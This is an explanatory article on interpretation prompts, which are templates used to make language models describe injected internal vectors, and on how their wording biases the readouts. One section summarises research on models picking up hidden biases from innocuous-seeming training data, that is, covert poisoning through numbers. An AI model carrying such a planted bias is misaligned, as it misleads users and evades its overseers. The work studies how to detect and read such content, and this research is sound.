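# How the wording of an interpretation prompt shapes a language model's description of an internal vector

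## How a model is asked to describe an internal vector

An interpretation prompt is a short text with a gap in it. Researchers fill the gap with a list of numbers from inside a language model, then give the result to a language model to continue. If the method works, the continuation describes the numbers in ordinary English. The technique is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and its best-known versions date from early 2024. Its main weakness is that the text around the gap also influences the output, so a badly worded prompt can produce a fluent description that has little to do with the numbers.

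A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then rewrites. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, explain that each layer computes a token's new vector from the previous layer's vectors for that token and all the tokens before it. At first, the vector for "Wales" represents little more than the word on its own. A few layers later, it can represent Diana, Princess of Wales, if the preceding words were "Diana, Princess of". The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, but the intermediate vectors never appear in the output.

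A language model's internal vectors hold its intermediate results, but a person cannot read them, since there are typically thousands of numbers for each token at each layer. Older tools extract some information from them. A probe is a small classifier that can tell, for example, whether a vector encodes positive or negative sentiment, but somebody has to choose the property in advance and collect labelled examples. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector and gives a ranking of single tokens. A description in sentences could mention something nobody had thought to look for, which makes such descriptions attractive for safety testing. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* presents them as a way to learn, before a release, what the company's model Claude represents but does not write.

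The subject model is the one under study. The reader model, which may be the subject model itself, receives the vector and writes a description of it, called the readout. The template is the fixed prompt text around the gap where the vector is inserted, and the placeholder is the token that marks the gap.

### One injection, step by step

The usual notation comes from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). A subject model $M$ runs on a source prompt $S$, a sequence of tokens $s_1,\dots,s_n$, and $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. In the paper's opening illustration, $S$ contains the word "CEO", and $i$ is the position of that word. The vector is the model's representation of "CEO" at layer $\ell$, which includes information from the earlier words of the sentence.

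The template $T$ (they call it the target prompt) is a list of repetitions:

`cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?`

*Patchscopes* (Caciularu and Ghandeharioun, 2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains why this nearly meaningless prompt is useful. A model that predicts the next word tends to continue the pattern, so it should repeat whatever word replaces the question mark. The injection puts a vector there instead of a word.

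1. Run $M$ on $S$ and record $h_i^{\ell}$.
2. Apply a mapping $f$ to it. In the simplest case $f$ changes nothing. A reader that is a different model may need a real conversion, because its vectors can have another length or another layout.
3. Run the reader model $M^*$ on $T$ as far as a target layer $\ell^*$.
4. At the target position $i^*$, the question mark, overwrite the reader's own vector with $f(h_i^{\ell})$, and let the remaining layers run and the reader write.

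In symbols, step 4 is $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$. The items $(S, i, M, \ell)$ determine which vector to inspect, and the items $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$ determine how to inspect it.

The reader never receives $S$, so anything the readout contains about the source sentence has to pass through that one vector. But as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the layers after $\ell^*$ keep computing and can add information of their own. A correct readout therefore shows that the reader can get the information out of the vector with the help of those layers, not that the vector held all of it.

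Caciularu and Ghandeharioun report a result with the same template. Their source prompt begins "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", and they take the vector at "It" in the fourth layer. The reader outputs "Patchscopes". From this they conclude that the model has resolved the pronoun by the fourth layer. This is a single selected example, but the inference looks fair, since the word "Patchscopes" doesn't appear in the template and a list of repetitions is unlikely to suggest it.

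### Three families of reader

Patchscopes uses the reader without extra training, as does *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024), which was developed at about the same time. *SelfIE* builds on a chat model's ability to summarise a passage on request, and puts the vector where the passage would stand. In most of its experiments, on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, the template has five consecutive placeholders, which all take the same vector at layer 3, and already includes the opening of the model's reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the drawback of using a reader without extra training. A vector from elsewhere can put the reader into a state unlike anything in its original training, and the readout may then distort or lose part of the information in the vector.

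One remedy is to train a model to answer questions about vectors. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tune a model on vectors paired with questions and answers. In an example reproduced by Barez and colleagues, the subject model processes an instruction to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train models they call activation oracles on a wider mix of tasks. A user gives the oracle the layer number, one question mark as a placeholder for each vector, and any question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The method rescales each vector and adds it to the placeholder's own state, whereas Patchscopes overwrites that state. The main change in wording is that the template now includes a question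 written by each user.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use a fixed request instead of questions. They train two models together, one to turn a vector into text and the other to rebuild the vector from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the higher the reward for the text. The prompt template requests four or five snippets about the vector's "semantic content". Because it is the same for every vector, it gives no clue that a particular vector has to do with, say, Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count this as an advantage over an oracle, which could be asked directly whether the subject model took the user for a Russian speaker and guess the answer from the question. A weakness of their training objective is that text can allow good reconstruction without being readable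 or true.

### Where the words of a readout come from

In one test, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the template "The largest city in x", where "x" is the placeholder for a vector taken from the last token of "United States" in a Wikipedia passage. If the readout contains "New York City", the vector may encode that name, or it may encode only "United States" and the reader model may supply the city from facts stored in its weights. The words "largest city in" also make famous cities likely even without the vector. If the passage mentioned New York before "United States", the vector may also carry a trace of that earlier text, which the reader model recovers.

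The test cannot show whether a fact came from the vector or from the reader. With GPT-J as both subject and reader, Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that the model could already produce within 20 tokens when given an ordinary written prompt. This filter is sensible for studying facts the model has, but it also guarantees that the reader could supply the answer itself once the vector identified the subject. They counted a trial as correct if the answer appeared in the first 20 tokens of the readout for at least one choice of target layer. The method found a country's currency in 51.0% of cases, against 17.7% for a probe, and a company's chief executive in 47.8%, against 5.0%. It was significantly better than the probe on six of twelve tasks. Part of the margin may reflect a lack of data for the probe, since half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing it.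 The results do support the claim that the vector and reader together are often enough to produce the fact.

Recovered source text is the least intuitive source of a description, and perhaps the most troublesome for trained readers. For example, a reader that reconstructs the instruction about triumphant hubris from the vector can then answer the question by reading comprehension. Its answer would be correct, but anyone with the prompt could have given it without looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found this shortcut, called text inversion, to be severe and widespread in existing readers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) asks whether such readers offer anything more. Recovered text can still be informative. "Patchscopes" also came from the source prompt, but it was informative because the question was which earlier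 word the model had linked to the pronoun.

For a question with two competing answers, $a$ and $b$, a little bookkeeping separates the template's contribution from the rest. Write $p(a \mid T, v)$ for the probability that the reader gives to $a$ under template $T$ with vector $v$ in place, and $p(a \mid T)$ for the probability with no injection, when the placeholder keeps its own state. Then

$$\log\frac{p(a \mid T, v)}{p(b \mid T, v)} \;=\; \log\frac{p(a \mid T)}{p(b \mid T)} \;+\; \Delta_T(v).$$

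The left side is the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ in the readout. The first term on the right is the template's own log-odds, which measures its bias toward one answer. $\Delta_T(v)$ is the shift that the vector causes.

Suppose a template asks whether a review is positive. Without a vector, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, so the log-odds of "yes" are 1.39 (natural logarithm). With the vector, the probability of "yes" drops to 0.6 and the log-odds to 0.41. The answer is still "yes", but the log-odds changed by −0.98, so the vector pushed the answer towards "no" and the template's bias towards "yes" outweighed it.

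The equation only defines $\Delta_T(v)$ as whatever remains after the subtraction; it doesn't establish anything about how the model reads the vector. The subscript marks that the shift can depend on the template $T$. For an idealised reasoner that treated the template as a prior and the vector as independent evidence, the shift would equal $\log\,[\,p(v \mid a)/p(v \mid b)\,]$ under every template, so measuring it under one would be enough. A language model need not behave that way. Above the target layer, the vector and the words of the template mix at every step, so the same vector can change the odds of "yes" against "no" a lot under a question about sentiment and hardly at all under a list of repetitions. The shift also depends on the choice of "no injection" as the baseline. A question mark has its own state, and replacing that state with a vector of zeros would change the first term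 and therefore the shift.

Chen and colleagues use a similar subtraction. They noticed that the reader often keeps writing after the vector has nothing more to contribute. In their example, the readout "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may hold only "Mount Everest", and the rest may follow from those two words. They give each token of the readout a relevancy score, which is its probability with the vector in place minus its probability without it, given the same preceding tokens. A token that the reader would have written anyway scores near zero. Because the score subtracts probabilities rather than log-odds, it compresses changes near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 and a rise from 0.90 to 0.99 both score 0.09, although the odds increase by less than half in the first case and elevenfold in the second.

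Both subtractions remove only the template's contribution. If the vector encodes "United States" and the reader supplies the city, "New York" still has a high probability because of the injection, so it remains in $\Delta_T(v)$ with everything else the vector caused. Recovered source text remains there for the same reason.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw the dependence on $T$ as much of the method's appeal. A probe can only choose among the classes in its training data, whereas a new template takes one line of text and makes a new measurement. "The capital of X is" tests whether the reader can get a capital city out of a country's vector, and "Tell me facts about X" tests whether the model has identified which entity a name refers to. They also used a template that lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in a bare "x". Unlike a list of repetitions, this template lets the reader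 answer with a description. They applied it layer by layer to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the first two layers, the reader described a country in the United Kingdom. By the fourth it described a title held by queens, and at the sixth it named Diana herself, with her dates.

Two people who use different templates on the same vector can get different descriptions, and the procedure gives them no way to tell how much of the difference reflects the vector's contents. There was also little guidance on which template to write. In July 2024, Hussein and colleagues acknowledged that they had no general guidelines for designing these prompts, only a few rules of thumb about layers and positions.

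## Choosing the wording, the placeholder and the injection scale

Most templates take one of a few forms. Each form brings out a particular kind of content and assumes something about the vector, so choosing a form rules out some answers. In the table below, the unfinished sentence and the few-shot list come from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, and the summary request comes from Chen and colleagues. The definition question and the repetition request come from *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024).

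| Form | Text | What it can recover | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished sentence | `The capital of X is` | One fact about an entity | The vector stands for a place with a capital |
| Definition question | `What is the meaning of the word "X"?`, with the reply already begun: `The meaning of the word "X" is "` | A concept, as a phrase or sentence | The vector stands for a word with a dictionary meaning |
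| Repetition request | `Repeat "X" four times exactly as it is written.` | A token, with its spelling | The vector stands for something that a person could type |
| Few-shot list | `cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?` | Whatever kind of thing the examples show | The vector belongs with the examples |
| Summary request | `[passage] Please summarize the previous passage:` | The gist of a longer text | The vector carries a message |

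A reader model that has to continue "The meaning of the word X is" will write a definition whatever the vector represents. This works for a vector that represents "phone", but not for one that represents a grammatical pattern or the fact that a text is in Spanish. No definition would be right in those cases, and a wrong one looks much like a right one. *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) gives a looser wording, "The meaning of X is:", which allows names and phrases. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) still adapts the stricter wording as its untrained baseline for describing features, and uses "Briefly define the word" for chat-tuned models. That baseline is at a disadvantage if many of the features don't correspond to words.

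### Two templates for the features of Gemma 2B

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits a model's internal activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at any time. Each part has its own direction in the model's internal space, called an SAE feature. The usual way to work out what a feature stands for, automatic interpretation, is to collect the passages on which it is most active and have a large language model look for a pattern. This requires records of the feature's activity over millions of tokens and a capable model to read the passages. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to do without either. They multiplied the feature's direction by a number, the injection scale, and put the result in place of "X" in an unfinished definition, at layer 2 of Gemma 2B, the small Google model that the features came from. The model then completed the definition.

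One of their features is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Its automatic label correctly identified the word. The definition template gave the broader meaning of compiling, with no hint that the feature tracks one particular word. Another feature is active only on words that begin with "Char". Gemma defined it as a gift, presumably by way of "charity", and as something "beautiful, pleasant, or charming". These definitions make sense to someone who already knows what the feature tracks, but nobody could infer the four letters from them.

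Kharlapenko and colleagues then asked the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it. In this repetition template, the model's reply already contains a numbered list, with "X" on the first three lines and an open quotation mark on the fourth. The template recovered the "Char" tokens to some extent. Most failures were a blank or the word "repeat", which the model had probably copied from the instruction. When the template failed completely on a feature, the output was "repeat" or a blank at most scales and unconnected tokens at the rest. These failures are easy to recognise, which is an advantage over the definition template, whose failures are fluent English.

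To compare their method with automatic interpretation on many features, they took half of the layer 6 features from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features with automatic labels. They generated 32 explanations per feature, at scales from 0 to 200, and removed cases with a weak signal. They then used Llama 70B to check whether the explanations agreed with the label. Its output indicated agreement for about 51% of features when given all 32 explanations, and for about 54% when given the three that scored best on a measure of signal quality.

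Kharlapenko and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the features where Llama had found a disagreement and judged them by hand. They did this twice, once with more leniency for answers that gave the meaning but missed the word, and once strictly.

| Verdict on 100 disputed features | Forgiving | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's own explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only the automatic label correct | 9 | 21 |
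| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but the right explanation not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

In total, the model's own explanations are right for 68 features and the automatic labels for 44 under the forgiving count, but the strict totals are 59 and 60. The explanations lead only under the forgiving count, which accepts a meaning as correct when the feature tracks a word, and the definition template is worded to elicit a meaning. Llama was also a poor judge, since both descriptions were correct by the forgiving count in 35 of the 100 cases it marked as disagreements.

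The comparison has other weaknesses. Neuronpedia's labels were a weak baseline because they came from GPT-3.5, which had seen only a few of each feature's strongest examples. All the features came from one layer of one small model. When a reader asked in the comments under *Self-explaining SAE features* what had served as ground truth, the team replied that they had used their own judgement, based on a random sample of texts at different levels of activity, and that it was "potentially very inaccurate". The reader replied that features often look tied to one word but turn out to be active on it only some of the time. Kharlapenko and colleagues drew a modest conclusion, which seems about right for the evidence. They weren't confident that anyone should prefer their method to automatic labels, and they recommended reading both where possible because the two make different mistakes.

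### How strongly to inject

At low scales, Gemma gave contradictory definitions for the same feature. At high scales, it gave generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". That is close to a definition of "word", the noun in the template. Plausibly, the model could no longer interpret the vector and defined that noun instead. If so, the wording determines the generic answers, and a template about a "concept" or a "passage" would produce different ones.

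The best scale differs from feature to feature, and reading 32 explanations for each is slow. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore looked for a measure that could choose the scale automatically. Write $v$ for the feature's direction, $s$ for the scale and $r(s)$ for the model's vector at the last token of the template, in layer 16, after the injection of $s\,v$. Self-similarity is the cosine of the angle between that vector and the feature:

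$$\mathrm{sim}(s) = \cos\big(r(s),\, v\big).$$

The idea is that if the model has picked up the signal, some of it should be present at the position from which the answer begins. But self-similarity keeps rising past the best scale, well into the range where answers are generic. A stronger injection can leave a larger trace whether or not the model can interpret it. The measure is more useful for spotting features that the method can't explain, because their self-similarity often stays low at every scale. Even then, it produces both false positives and false negatives. One feature, related to "Sara" and "trace", had high self-similarity although both templates failed on it.

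Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that a value above roughly 0.01 generally indicates success. That is a low bar, because two random directions in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional space typically have a cosine about 0.02 above or below zero. Comparing each value with the one at scale zero would be safer.

Their other measure is the entropy of the first token of the answer, which is low when the model is sure how to begin:

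$$H(s) = -\sum_t p(t \mid T, s\,v)\,\log p(t \mid T, s\,v).$$

The sum runs over all possible first tokens $t$, and $T$ is the template. Entropy tends to grow at high scales, and in their examples it often had a local minimum between 30 and 50, frequently at the best scale. But the global minimum is usually at a lower scale, and sometimes at zero, where the vector contributes nothing. This is expected if the template has a strong prior, or built-in bias. The model then gives one first token a high probability even without an injected vector, so low entropy can come from either the template or the vector.

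They normalised the two measures and combined them as $w \cdot \mathrm{sim}(s) - (1-w) \cdot H(s)$, with a weight $w$ that they didn't tune much. The combination put the best scale among its top three far more often than either measure did alone. They call their theoretical case for entropy highly speculative and report only weak experimental support for it. They also tried classifier-free guidance, which contrasts the run with one on an average word vector, but it brought no significant improvement.

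One commenter suggested the much simpler rule of scaling the feature until it is as long as the average vector of the other tokens in the prompt. This lets the experimenter set the scale without looking at any readout, but nobody in the thread reported testing it. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) notes that most vectors work only within a narrow range of scales, and replaces the hand-set scale with a small trained adapter.

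Jacobi and Niv show how much the scale can matter outside SAEs. In each layer, a component called the multilayer perceptron computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. When Jacobi and Niv injected these updates unchanged, the readouts made almost no sense. For the layer 5 update at "ppers", the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the readout was "Chemical Compound" at scale 3, "Rock band" at 9 and "Band from California" at 12. They found a similar effect for whole vectors. At layer 4 of "Alexander the Great", the readout named Barack Obama at the original strength and an ancient Greek king at three times that strength.

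Each of these examples is persuasive, but the overall comparison favours amplification by design. Jacobi and Niv tried scales of 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and others between them, where 1 is ordinary Patchscopes. Their method therefore had at least six chances to succeed, while the baseline had one. Their software also picks the best scale by using a sentence-comparison model to compute each output's cosine similarity to a reference text. Such a text is available for "Saturday Night Live", but not for a vector whose meaning is unknown.

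### What the placeholder contributes

Much of the practical advice on placeholders comes from the same comment thread. For the "mission" feature, a reader named Nguyen replaced "word" in the definition template with "concept" or "number", which changed the explanations slightly at higher scales. Nguyen then cut the template down to the bare placeholder, `"X"?`, with the reply already begun as `"X" "`. At high scales the explanations drifted towards letters and characters, and Nguyen concluded that the model was reading "X" as a letter. Replacing "X" with the token that Gemma's vocabulary reserves for undecipherable text seemed to help. Nguyen found the results clearer for the "mission", "cute", "collection" and "Char" features, and estimated that the exact token appeared about 80% of the time for "Char".

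The injection overwrites "X", but "X" can still leak, probably because Kharlapenko and colleagues inject at layer 2. By then, the tokens after the placeholder have already drawn information from the original "X" in the layers below, and overwriting its state doesn't undo that. Injecting at the input embedding, before the first layer, would remove "X" before any later token could draw on it. Nguyen later tried earlier layers on three features and found the explanations clearer and more direct, which is consistent with this account.

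All this evidence is informal and comes from one person judging a few features by eye. The posted samples are also less encouraging than the summary. Five of the six "Char" readouts from the final template contain "char", but they give it made-up definitions (a quantity, a sheet of felt or a person of small size). Some later support comes from tasks in which a model has to report on an injected vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues for sensitivity to prompt wording, and Lindsey for dependence on the layer and strength of the injection.

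Nguyen's most impressive result is the hardest to attribute to the vector. It used a longer template containing five to ten passages on which the feature is active, with the feature's own word masked in each. Gemma named "compile" every time, at all scales from 10 to 100. But it could have guessed the word from the passages alone, and Nguyen posted no readouts from the same prompt without the vector. For "Char", the readouts mentioned the Catholic Church and a prison ministry, topics that evidently came from the passages.

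Chen and colleagues repeat the placeholder. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried several copies in a row, but this worked badly with the repetition request and, as far as they remembered, hardly improved the definitions.

### Bland questions at rising strength

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, do not use a placeholder. They study how a model can pick up a hidden bias from harmless-looking training data, in this case lists of random numbers. To create the bias, they add a vector to a "teacher" model's activations while it writes the numbers. They then recover a similar vector from the numbers alone and need to find out what it represents.

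Their method is to add the recovered vector at every token, across a band of layers, and ask the model a fixed set of short questions such as "What is this?", "Where are you?" and "Who is that?". They repeat the questions at strengths from 0 to 10. Since no question mentions a word, a meaning or a topic, they attribute any systematic pattern in the answers to the vector. They don't need to choose a scale either. GPT-4o receives the whole transcript, from normal answers at the bottom to incoherent ones at the top, and writes a hypothesis about the vector. (The paper mentions 20 questions, but its appendix lists 19, with "Who were you?" twice.)

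Another model scores each hypothesis against the true bias from 0 to 3. Scores above 2 generally mean the description is good enough to identify the bias. On DeepSeek-7B-Chat, the nine vectors for a favourite animal averaged between 2.88 and 3. Eight vectors for whole statements, such as "AI is superior to humans", ranged from 1.5 to 3. The same procedure gave scores close to zero on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

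These are good scores, but the vectors were easy cases for this method. Morgulis and Hewitt had trained the original vectors to make a model produce a particular phrase, and at high strength the model repeats that phrase in reply to anything, so a bland question is enough to elicit it. A vector that represents something without making the model mention it might leave the answers unchanged until the injection is strong enough to make them incoherent. Morgulis and Hewitt acknowledge that not every steering vector corresponds to a word or phrase.

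The questions are neutral, but the instructions to GPT-4o are much less so. GPT-4o is told that the object is a "hidden bias vector" and that the answers will degrade as the strength rises, then asked which concept or direction the vector represents. It therefore has reason to expect a single bias, and it has no option to report that it found no pattern. The near-zero score for unbiased data shows only that GPT-4o failed to guess the specific bias in the judge's reference answer. It may still have confidently named some other bias, and for an unknown vector there would be no reference answer to reveal the mistake. The word "bias" could also have helped GPT-4o with the whole statements, many of which express prejudice or conspiracy theories.

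### Examples as templates for learned prompts

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had to describe an unusual kind of vector. A learned prompt is a series of vectors, found by training, that goes in front of an input and makes an unchanged model perform a task such as sorting news. The vectors don't correspond to any text. Their method, InSPEcT, uses a few-shot list of other tasks with the labels for each, and ends in one placeholder per vector:

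`Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear | … | x x x x x x x`

The researchers wrote eight task descriptions, none for a task in the evaluation, and sampled from them to build three templates for each learned prompt. They averaged the scores across the templates because language models are sensitive to wording. At best, the readouts named every label of the task and overlapped heavily with reference descriptions written in advance. The readouts became more accurate as the learned prompt became better at its task.

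Ramati and colleagues wanted the examples to influence only the format of a readout. To check this, they ran two learned prompts with an empty template and with the nonsense text "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". With the empty template, the prompt for sorting news produced a list that began "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" and included all four correct labels. The prompt for judging film reviews produced a passage about a reviewer who was very positive about a movie. A template without words can't have suggested either answer, so this is strong evidence that the vectors encoded the task. The formats varied too much for automatic scoring, so Ramati and colleagues kept the examples.

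Their published readouts suggest that the examples also supplied some of the content. One readout for the film-review task is "give feedback on a product: positive, negative, or neutral". The task doesn't involve products, but one of the eight example descriptions is about customer feedback. Another readout, for a five-level version of the film task, is "Is the information in this sentence good or bad?", and one of the eight begins "Is the information in this sentence correct?". The share of correct labels, one of their two scores, would not reveal such borrowing. The emotion example also closely resembles the two film-review tasks, so it is more related to them than the rule of excluding evaluated tasks implies.

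Ramati and colleagues also used a prompt without examples, which asked "What features are used for classifying each label in the following task", followed by the placeholders. They applied it to prompts learned from a dataset in which certain words give away the answer. They counted those words in the readouts and subtracted the count for an untrained prompt, to remove words that the question elicits by itself. The telltale words appeared in the readouts early in training. When a readout contained one, the model's predictions also leaned towards the matching class (sign test, p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹). This connects the readout to the model's behaviour, which the overlap scores cannot do.

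### A first draft

A neutral template has a prior that favours none of the answers at issue, and its readouts change more with the vector than with the wording. No template is neutral for every question. The experiments so far are too small to prove that any wording is best, but they support some rules for a first draft.

- Leave out every noun that classifies the vector, such as "word", "passage" or "bias", unless there is independent reason to think it applies. Where the sentence needs one, write a second version with a different noun.
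- Keep the fixed text short, and keep likely answers out of it. This includes examples that come from a neighbouring topic, and passages from which a reader could guess the answer. A question that lists its possible answers needs separate justification.
- Use a placeholder with as little meaning of its own as possible, and inject at the input embedding if the method allows it.
- Prefer a wording whose failures are easy to recognise. A readout of "repeat" wastes less time than a plausible false definition.
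- For a vector of unknown type, start with both a definition request and a repetition request, since each can miss what the other finds.
- Fix the rule for choosing the scale before reading any output, and keep the readouts from all the scales. A description that appears at one scale out of 32 is weak evidence, particularly if somebody chose that scale because the description looked right.
- If a second model summarises the readouts, describe the injection to it in the plainest terms and allow "no consistent pattern" as an answer.

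## Deciding what the question may give away

The safest template contains none of the likely answers, but the reader model may then fail to produce an answer at all. The template can help by listing the possible answers or by stating that somebody has inserted a vector. Each of these hints also changes what the model outputs when the vector contains nothing relevant, so researchers have to measure a hint's effect both with and without the relevant information in the vector.

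### The car-wash question

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, measured the effect of listing the answers. The study starts with a user who wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Language models often get this wrong. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the question 210 times under five system prompts, with and without extended reasoning. The model recommended walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Even a system prompt that placed the car in the user's driveway made little difference.

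Jo wanted to know whether the recommendation to walk was settled before the model wrote it. Jo selected 22 responses, 16 that recommended walking and 6 that recommended driving, and took vectors from the middle layer at six positions in each. The vectors were read with the public activation oracle that Karvonen and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B. Five positions came before the recommendation. The sixth was a short span that began with the recommendation. It served as a positive control because the model is already writing its recommendation there, so the oracle should report it if the prompt template works.

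Jo first asked the oracle "What answer is this model going to give?" and got "walk" in 3 of the 16 cases with a single vector, in 3 with a majority vote over five tokens, and in 2 with the whole span inserted together. Most of the failures were blanks. In the voting version, the oracle gave "no answer" at least four times out of five for ten of the 16 responses. Jo then changed only the question, keeping the same vectors, positions and injection method.

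| Question to the oracle | "Walk" found, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

Only the last question reached the pass mark of roughly 10, which Jo had set before comparing the wordings. A researcher who had stopped at the first question would have concluded that the vectors, or the oracle, carried almost no information. Jo recommends running a positive control for each wording before believing a negative result, and the table supports this.

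The table is weaker evidence for listing the answers. Five of the nine extra hits came from replacing one open question with another that also names no options. All three questions went to the same 16 responses, so a paired sign test applies. Regardless of how the hits overlapped, the difference between 2 and 11 gives a p-value below 0.03, while the difference between 7 and 11 gives one of at least 0.125. The data therefore show that wording matters, but not how much of the improvement came from the list.

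### What eleven hits are worth

A question that offers two answers will usually get one of them, whatever the vector contains. Jo therefore ran the closed question on vectors from eight unrelated prompts, about topics such as philosophy, recipes and code. Of 24 readouts, 19 gave "drive", 4 gave "walk" and one gave both. Excluding the readout that gave both, the default rate for "walk" is 4 in 23, or 17%.

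At that rate, 16 readouts with no relevant information would contain about three "walks":

$$16 \times \tfrac{4}{23} \approx 2.8.$$

Eleven hits is far more than that. The default rate is uncertain because it rests on only 23 readouts. But even if it were 39%, roughly the top of its 95% confidence interval, we would expect about six hits, and would see eleven or more less than 2% of the time. The interval is probably too narrow, since it treats the readouts as independent even though three came from each prompt. A "walk" readout is therefore informative, but a "drive" readout is weak evidence, because the oracle answers "drive" four times out of five on text that has nothing to do with cars.

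The same correction narrows the gap between the questions. Suppose the oracle reads the answer correctly in $s$ cases and falls back on its default in the rest. Then $s + (16-s)\cdot\frac{4}{23} = 11$, which gives $s \approx 10$. For "What is the model recommending?", the default rate of "walk" is probably close to zero, because nothing in the question suggests the word, so nearly all of its seven hits should be correct readings. The comparison of about ten with about seven is rough, because Jo reports a baseline only for the closed question.

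Before running the baseline, Jo wrote down that a "walk" share between 40% and 60% would support a genuine signal, and that 70% or more would indicate a bias towards "walk". The share was below 40%, which makes the "walk" readouts more convincing. However, the positive control now worked for only one answer. At the control position, the oracle found "drive" in three of the six responses that recommended driving, a lower rate than on the unrelated prompts.

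### Had the model already decided?

Jo asked the closed question about the position just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking (p = 0.005 against the default rate, in a one-sided Fisher test). It also answered "walk" for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo interprets this to mean that "walk" is the model's default state, and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late.

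Jo's two checks on all 110 readouts from before the recommendation are good evidence that the oracle wasn't simply repeating the injected tokens. The concern was that it had recovered nearby words, since the reasoning is full of "walk" and "drive". The oracle answered "walk" in only 2 of the 8 cases where the injected tokens included "walk", compared with 64 of the 102 where they didn't. It also answered "walk" for five of the eight spans that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk".

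The wider context had more influence. When the 25 tokens on either side contained only "walk", 12 of 13 readouts said "walk". When they contained only "drive", three of six said "drive". Jo accepts that such readouts can't be interpreted individually. But in 89 of the 110 cases both words were nearby, and 52 of those readouts said "walk" while 20 said "drive". Since each response produced five readouts, Jo then compared whole responses. "Walk" had the majority in 15 of the 22 responses but in only one of the eight unrelated prompts (p = 0.01). Among the 16 walking responses alone, it had the majority in nine, a marginal result (p = 0.051).

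These checks don't test whether the oracle's answer comes from its own training, which seems the more serious problem. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-8B nearly always answers "walk" to this question. If a vector conveys only that somebody is deciding how to get to a car wash 100 metres away, the oracle could supply "walk" without reading any decision from the vector. That would explain why it also answered "walk" for the responses that ended in "drive", even though at least five of the six came from runs with extended reasoning. The unrelated prompts can't rule this out, since they contain no car wash. There is slight evidence against it from the very start of the response, where the whole question is already available. The oracle answered "walk" there for only 6 of the 16 walking responses, compared with 10 just before the recommendation, but the increase isn't significant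 (p = 0.34).

Jo calls the results on vectors preliminary and lists the main limits: one model, one task, one layer, and a small, non-random sample. The comparison of wordings is more reliable than the claim about early decisions because it only requires the vectors to stay the same while the question changes.

### Why a list of answers can help, and what it costs

Jo conjectures that predicting an answer in open form is outside the oracle's training, while choosing between two options is close to the questions it was trained on. No experiment in the study tests this. The conjecture would explain why "What is the model recommending?" did better than the first question if recommendations were a more familiar subject, but a similar explanation could be given for almost any ordering of the three questions.

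A simpler mechanism could also contribute, because Jo's oracle always wrote its most probable continuation. If an open question gives "no answer" a probability of 0.6, "walk" 0.3 and "drive" 0.1, the oracle writes "no answer", although the vector has made "walk" three times as likely as "drive". If the question allows only "walk" and "drive", the probability of "walk" rises to 0.75 and the oracle writes it. In this case, listing the options adds no information and only removes the answer that kept the oracle from writing "walk". Someone with access to the model's probabilities could learn the same thing from the open question by comparing the probabilities of "walk" and "drive".

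Removing the third answer is also the main drawback of the closed question. For a recipe or a piece of code, "no answer" would have been correct, but the closed question almost never allowed it. The correct answer may also be missing from the list. Six of Jo's 210 responses recommended neither option, and a model could also be undecided or about to ask where the car is. A reader limited to "walk or drive" would reduce all of these cases to one of those two words. Adding "neither" or "cannot tell" to the list is easy, but it needs its own baseline because a reader may favour that option too.

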